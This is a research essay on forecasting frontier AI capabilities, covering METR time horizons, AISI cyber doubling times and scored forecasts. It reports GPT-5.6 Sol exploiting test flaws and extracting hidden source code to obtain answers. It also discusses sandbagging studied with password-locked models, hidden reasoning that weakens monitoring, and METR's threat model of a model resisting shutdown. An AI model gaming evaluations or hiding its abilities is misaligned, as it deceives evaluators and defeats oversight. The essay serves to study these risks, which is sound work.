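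Once the model is trained, the reviewer can look for inconsistent results. For example, a cyber score far below what the model's other scores predict may point to poor elicitation or sandbagging. The model may instead be weak at cyber tasks, so the gap is a reason to test further.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also estimate how reliable each prediction is. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions rated most reliable. Predictions are better when the test has been run on many models, when a closely related test exists, and when the data includes recent models similar to the new one. A new test for a dangerous ability will probably fail to meet at least the first of these conditions.

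The reviewer can't use other developers' published models to verify the developer's estimate of its own efficiency. If the developer says its new recipe will get less out of each unit of compute than the last one did, the reviewer can use those models to see whether that would be unusual, but checking the claim itself requires the developer's own small runs.

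## How accurate have dated forecasts of frontier models been?

Forecasts that name a date have missed in both directions. Three of them put the best score on one coding benchmark 6 to 11 points too high. Forecasts were mostly too low for advanced mathematics and for the length of tasks models could complete by the end of 2026, and one was decades too late. All of these forecasts were about the frontier rather than a particular training run.

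### Agents on three benchmarks

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six forecasting methods. Two use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four use a straight line to predict a measure of general ability from one of those inputs, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure. The measure is either the first factor from Ruan and colleagues' analysis or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and ratings work as in chess.

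The researchers tested all six methods on past results, using 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They chose the method that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from its Elo rating, because it was competitive in the test and outsiders usually know a frontier model's release date and Elo rating even when its compute is secret. However, the leaderboard mostly covers question answering, while the published forecasts were for agents.

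They made separate forecasts for low elicitation, meaning a simple, untuned scaffold, and for high elicitation, based on the best reported results. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, the capture-the-flag exercises. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where 1.0 is expert level, they made only a low-elicitation forecast, of 0.73.

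The 87% forecast is the easiest to score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best SWE-bench Verified result at the end of 2025 was 81%, so the forecast was 6 points too high. Comparing that result with the low-elicitation forecast would have made the same method look 27 points too low. For the same reason, a developer's best Cybench result can't show whether the 55% forecast was accurate. Developers usually publish what their best set-up achieved, and nobody may ever publish the low-elicitation result.

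Some of the researchers had thought their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted almost all their curves to models that predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One possible reason the forecasts were too high instead is that some benchmarks have a ceiling below 100%, because their last unsolved tasks are broken or mislabelled. On those benchmarks, an S-curve that levels off at 100% will rise too far.

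The forecasts of when models would reach a given level had very wide ranges. With high elicitation, Apollo Research expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. It expected expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of nearly eight years is too wide to help a developer plan safeguards that take several months to build.

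### A six-month bound inside a risk argument

Planners sometimes need only an upper bound on capabilities rather than a central estimate. If they can show that models will stay below some level until a given date, they can rely on an inability argument until then. METR made such an argument in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR asked whether OpenAI's development over the following six months could lead to AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or to a model that acquires money and computers and keeps itself running while people try to shut it down. METR did not look at misuse, so its argument doesn't cover an attacker who uses the model for hacking.

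METR started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon. Agents attempted 170 tasks, mostly in software, and METR fitted a curve of success rate against the time a human expert needs. The model had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take an expert 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was in line with the earlier trend.

A horizon that doubles every $d$ months grows as

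$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{(t-t_0)/d},$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at the starting date $t_0$. Both $H_0$ and $d$ are uncertain, so METR used a bootstrap, which means drawing random samples from the existing data and repeating the whole estimate on each one. Every sample gave a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR moved the starting date back 60 days, since OpenAI could have had equally capable models in-house before the release, and extended each sample's trend forward. For each future date it then took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only one sample in forty exceeds.

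By April 2026 that bound was 13 hours 25 minutes, which was cautious. Over the seven months from late September, 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 5 hours 24 minutes with a seven-month doubling time, or about 9 hours with a four-month doubling time. The bound is higher mainly because it allows for the chance that METR's initial estimate of the model was too low. METR thought most other reasonable calculations would also give less than 20 hours.

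METR reasoned that agents with a 50% horizon below 20 hours would still fail more than half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. It expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long. It also thought benchmarks overstated agents' abilities, because agents that solved hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A tenfold speed-up of research would need almost complete automation, since reviewing an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's on-trend agents over those six months was very low.

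The "on-trend" condition is important because METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. It had been making forward projections for only about eight months. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, backed by confidential information, that the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure were reasonable, and did not verify what OpenAI told it.

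### Did the bound hold?

The bound held for the OpenAI models that have been measured. METR later estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, at 6 hours 34 minutes, about half the bound. Its estimates for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, from February and March 2026, were slightly lower. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed GPT-5.5 as unmeasured in May 2026, and the argument was also meant to cover models that OpenAI had not released.

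The comparison is imperfect because METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes on the new set. Scaling the bound in the same proportion would raise it to nearly 20 hours. This conversion is rough because the new tasks also change the estimated growth rate, but it shows how much the choice of tasks can affect whether a forecast appears accurate.

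The conversion matters for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16-hour figure is above the original bound of 13 hours 25 minutes and below the converted one. Mythos Preview doesn't refute the forecast, because METR had made no claim about Anthropic's models. But the original bound was based on OpenAI's past growth, and anyone who had applied it to all frontier models would probably have been wrong before the six months were over.

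### When the tests run out of hard tasks

Mythos Preview's interval is so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it introduced the new task set in January 2026, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

Cheating adds a further problem. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends on what one does with these attempts:

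| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. A forecast of 20 hours for OpenAI's best model in June 2026 could be too high or far too low, and nobody can say which. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

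### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a similar record for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* defines a model's time horizon as the length of cyber task it completes 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, based on the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

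A developer might well have planned around either doubling time, although AISI did not offer them as predictions. If the developer's threshold were an 80% horizon of a little over four hours, which is four doublings from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the frontier would reach it in 32 months at the November rate and in under 19 at the February rate. The revision alone would have cut the lead time by 13 months, and the two new models then made even the February rate look too slow.

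The February figure does not depend on any single model. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. It is much less certain how far Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, so the published trend describes models working under a limit that a real attacker could exceed.

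AISI also found that a later version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it tested first. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. Anyone forecasting what "the next model" will do has to allow for improvements between versions with the same name.

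### Experts, superforecasters and AI 2027

People who forecast AI by judgment have mostly underestimated its progress, at least in mathematics and programming. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

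Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025, as part of a forecasting panel, he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

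Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster progress continued. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when on the lower part of an S-curve it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A safety team watching scores on a dangerous-capability test rise from 2% could easily make the same mistake.

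Todd, however, was writing in October 2026 about forecasts for the end of that year. By then a forecast that was too low could already have failed, while one that looked too high still had two months to come true. This selection effect can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, but the overall record may turn out to be less one-sided than it looked in October.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her own forecast too low well before the year it covered had ended. On 14 January 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model's horizon was then about 5 hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by year-end. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The model had solved 14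 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours for the end of the year. She may well be right, but METR's tasks can't reliably distinguish 24 hours from 100, so it may never be possible to score either forecast conclusively.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, by contrast predicted faster progress than occurred. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also predicted too high a score, 88%, for the end of 2025.

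The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions. They averaged within categories first, whereas a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. Their graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 66% as fast as the mistaken graph showed, but 104% as fast as a correct graph of their model would have shown.

Others thought even faster progress was plausible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes earlier arguments that METR's 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025 as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

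| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% in January 2026 | 81% at the end of 2025 (too high) |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% (too high) |
| Survey respondents, SWE-bench Verified | 88% at the end of 2025 | 81% (too high) |
| METR, limit on OpenAI's 50% time horizon | 13 h 25 min by April 2026 | 6 h 34 min was the highest measured (held) |
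| Todd, FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 (too low) |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 (too low) |
| Most of Todd's panel, 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 (too low) |
| Cotra, 50% time horizon | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | 16 hours or more by April 2026 (not yet due) |
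| AI researchers, major open maths problem | About 2054 | By October 2026 (too late) |

All three forecasts that were too high were for a benchmark on which models already scored above 70% by spring 2025. The forecasts that were most clearly too low were for tests on which models still did poorly. Nine forecasts are too few to establish a rule, but an inability argument also relies on tests on which models still do poorly.

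### Which trend to extend

Most of these errors came from the forecaster's choice of which stretch of history to extend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this with eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a finite date. It fits each curve to the data up to some point, measures how well the curve predicts the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats the exercise.

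The test covered four measures of progress. On three of them, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. These measures were METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), a mathematics index, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score much as Ho and colleagues did. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can't establish the rate of growth. On the fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

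A forecast based only on models without reasoning would have underestimated late-2025 scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's data, the best such model scored 128.8 in May 2024 and 135.8 in early February 2025. Extending the line through those two points gives about 143 for November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, a gain over the February score more than twice as large as the line predicted.

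A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have used the two-line method, because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to. In 2026, Epoch AI used hindsight to choose where to split the data. It dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and a smaller one in METR's horizons to October 2024. Todd's forecasts show that well-informed people still doubted in early 2025 that the acceleration would last. The test therefore supports refitting the trend when developers adopt a new way of training, but it does not help forecasters predict when that will happen.

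The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of task. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Hacking exercises can also be checked automatically, but much of the laboratory work behind a biological weapon cannot, so a forecaster has less reason to apply the faster trend to that work.

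### AI that speeds up AI research

By autumn 2026, the models themselves had become a possible cause of trend breaks. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3.

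In the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative versions of the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025. AI-driven research is therefore a doubtful explanation for the forecasts that failed early in 2026, but it is a better reason to distrust forecasts made now.

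In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*dprkay's Shortform*), dprkay (2026) offers another reading of the same graph. A one-time jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. The two readings imply different forecasts because a jump from a larger model won't recur until the company scales up again, while a steeper slope affects every later model.

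Even a moderate acceleration makes a bound like the one METR calculated for OpenAI much less reliable. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in six months, but it grows eightfold if progress is twice as fast. Few forecasters had allowed for such an acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

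When the danger is automated AI research, the trend break and the capability threshold are nearly the same event. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

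In November 2025, METR extrapolated a trend to argue that OpenAI's next models would not automate AI research. The argument assumed that the trend would not break, but AI that automates part of the research can break it long before producing the tenfold speed-up METR was worried about. A developer that makes such an argument therefore also needs direct evidence of how fast its own research is moving. Outsiders may not see that evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

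## Does a predicted score show that a dangerous-capability threshold will be crossed?

A predicted score can justify preparing for a threshold, but it doesn't show that the model will cross it. A capability threshold concerns what people could do with the finished model. The forecasts described so far predict only a benchmark score or a time horizon, often for a model that has had no post-training. What people can do with the finished model can be more or less than that score suggests. New tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one kind of software exploit from 5% to 71%, whereas novices in a biology laboratory did not clearly benefit from using models that score well on biology tests.

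### What post-training adds

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who knew each model's pretraining loss exactly and had a perfect curve from loss to capability would have predicted about the same score for both.

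In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), puts more weight on loss. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict text. Both could be right, since pretraining may limit what later training can bring out and still leave room for a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and o3.

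Loss can also improve without a matching change in capability scores. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on held-out data from its codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that this log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Two indices of general capability show no similar acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so two models with the same loss may gain different amounts from working longer on a problem.

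### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a fairly regular curve of its own, at least once a run is well under way. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) finding out how well it can be extrapolated. They fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

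where $R(C)$ is the share of problems the model solves after $C$ GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and $R_0$ is the share it solved at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that training recipes differ in the highest performance they can reach, and that a recipe that looks better with little compute can end up worse with more.

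An invented example shows why a short trial run may not reveal the ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at 20% with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 60% and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}000$, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and $C_{\text{mid}}=3{,}000$. After 300 GPU-hours, both models solve about 25% of the problems. After 30,000 GPU-hours, the first solves 57% and the second 75%.

Khatri and colleagues measured progress on held-out mathematics problems similar to those the model was trained on, and their longest extrapolation only doubled the compute. A developer planning a new pretraining run has no partial reinforcement-learning run to extrapolate from. It could try the planned reinforcement learning on its previous model to see how much each set of training tasks adds, but it would have to guess how a stronger starting model changes the score at which the curve levels off. The curve also doesn't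 predict skills outside the training tasks, such as how well a model trained to write software will be able to attack it.

The recent pace of improvement may also be partly temporary. Developers at first used far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase the reinforcement-learning share quickly. Once the two amounts are similar, reinforcement-learning compute can grow only about as fast as total compute, and a trend fitted to the earlier period would be too steep.

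### Token budgets and later versions

A finished model's score still depends on how many tokens evaluators let it use. The UK AI Security Institute's main cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with the same token limit.

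In the AI Security Institute's earlier paper on the range, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With 100 million, it averaged about six more, an increase as large as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and the institute expects it would do better with more. A forecast that a model will complete 16 steps is therefore incomplete without the token budget, and an attacker may have a larger budget than the evaluators.

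The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. The Mythos Preview that the institute first tested never finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but the later version described earlier did. The first version's failure was weak evidence that it lacked skill with industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, before it needed that skill.

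The ranges are also easier to attack than real targets, because nobody defends them and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. The institute therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. A forecaster who predicts the range score correctly would still need to estimate how much defenders would hinder the model.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from

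Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access mainly to organisations that would use it to find flaws in important software. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the model's ability to do so came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

An alternative explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning directly on hacking tasks. Hacking is unusually well suited to this kind of training because a computer can check whether an attack worked, and open-source software provides a huge number of targets. A company that tests its models for hacking ability also already has many of the environments it would need for training. This is conjecture from outside the company.

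The answer affects which forecasting methods can work. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer could forecast general ability with a ladder or an index such as Ho's, then estimate hacking ability from that. If Anthropic trained the skills directly, the forecaster has to know the training plan. Two runs with the same compute, data and loss could produce models with very different hacking ability, and a curve fitted to models that weren't trained to hack would underestimate one that was. The developer knows its own plan, but a regulator or an outside forecaster usually doesn't.

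A third possibility, which Anthropic's statement leaves open, is that heavy training on ordinary software work taught the model to hack without anyone intending it. A general index might then miss the change, and so might a forecaster who checked the training plan only for hacking tasks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides the best public evidence on the size of the jump. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

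The cause isn't clear from these figures, but a comparison of two checkpoints suggests that it lies in the later stages of training. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and the version released in April was much better. Checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters, so network size is unlikely to explain the difference. The improvement could equally have come from more general training or from practice at hacking.

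The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding unknown flaws, which is a separate skill. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. On curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly much better at developing exploits, but less clearly better at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

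Direct training on exploits would produce this uneven profile, but so would a general improvement if earlier models were already good at finding flaws. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which shows that the model was also far ahead on ordinary software tasks. I think this favours Anthropic's account over training on hacking alone, but it can't rule out heavier training on all kinds of software tasks, including hacking. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how much of the model's reinforcement learning used security tasks.

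### Novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the threshold usually concerns how much a model helps a person, which a test of the model alone can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this help. In a real laboratory, 153 novices worked on tasks that represent part of the process of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet.

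In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. That is about four people versus five, and the difference was not statistically significant. The models of that period already did well on biology benchmarks, so someone who had correctly predicted their scores could easily have overestimated how much the models would help a novice.

The models in the trial may still have helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core set that even a doubling, from about five people to ten, would have been hard to detect.

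A developer can't use this result to dismiss a forecast of high biology scores for its next model, because models have improved a good deal since mid-2025 and people with more training might use the same help better. The trial does give forecasters a second quantity to predict, which is how much a model with a given score improves people's success. A single trial of one generation of models is not enough to fit a curve to that quantity.

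### Benchmark tasks and real research

The same gap appears in AI research, where companies can observe how their own staff use agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the METR time horizons, at 80% success, of OpenAI's and Google's models. He then compared each estimate with the horizon he inferred from the company's internal work. The benchmark estimate was 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

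Naam also estimated that the best model of any company had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times the one for Google's, so those estimates must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from it:

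| Research tasks at OpenAI, by estimated human time | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave agents, so the rise since March may not be entirely due to better models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

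For Google, Naam relies on what the company published about its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, but finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

Part of the gap is a real difference between tests and work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a codebase. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though someone who knew the project might finish it faster. METR has also tried tasks that call for more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations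 useful.

Errors in METR's own measurements are too small to explain a factor of 33. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Measuring the gap at 80% success makes it look larger. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request or an experiment that could never have worked. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on very short ones. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two hours or a little more. That is at least ten times the 80% horizon that Naam infers,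 while on METR's tasks the ratio is about four. At 50% success, Naam's factor of 33 would shrink to roughly 10.

Ratios between horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of OpenAI's internal tasks, a 12-minute horizon could grow quickly after a modest improvement.

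Even a gap of 10 matters if the threshold concerns automated AI research, because that threshold is about real research, which a developer's records of its own work measure more directly than any benchmark. I wouldn't apply the same discount to hacking, because a researcher who delegates work wants it to succeed nearly every time, while an attacker can often check the result and try again. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, as long as the defenders don't notice the earlier attempts.

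### What a failed test can prove

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object more generally, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that a test can prove a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A model that fails a test may pass once somebody finds a better prompt, tool or form of training, and evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have found the best a model can do.

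CyberSecEval 2 tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the test's buffer overflows, a common error in how programs handle memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. An inability argument based on the first result would have been badly wrong, and so would any forecast that used the 5% as a data point.

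A developer may not need an absolute bound. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators have advantages over outsiders, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if somebody steals or publishes the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a state's specialists. An inability argument that covers only amateurs is therefore easier to defend than one that covers everyone.

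The Naptime example also supports a weaker conclusion than Barnett and Thiergart's, which is that the first evaluators did too little and a more thorough evaluation found the ability. This is why Goemans and colleagues, in their cyber template, ask evaluators to keep improving their methods until the returns diminish. Barnett and Thiergart could answer that returns may appear to have diminished just before someone has a better idea.

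Researchers can test elicitation methods on abilities they have hidden themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is reassuring about models that underperform on purpose, at least where evaluators have such demonstrations. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for a new kind of attack there may be no examples to train on. Reading a model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance may not fill that gap, because a safety argument that relies on models writing down their reasoning has a premise that also changes with scale. Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without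 writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

Barnett and Thiergart also criticise the most common way of forecasting danger from evaluations. A developer tests for a precursor, an easier ability that it expects to appear before the dangerous one, and assumes that scaling a little further is safe as long as models fail the test. The warning comes too late if models gain the precursor and then the dangerous ability between one test and the next. It may not come at all if a single change, such as a new scaffold, produces both abilities together.

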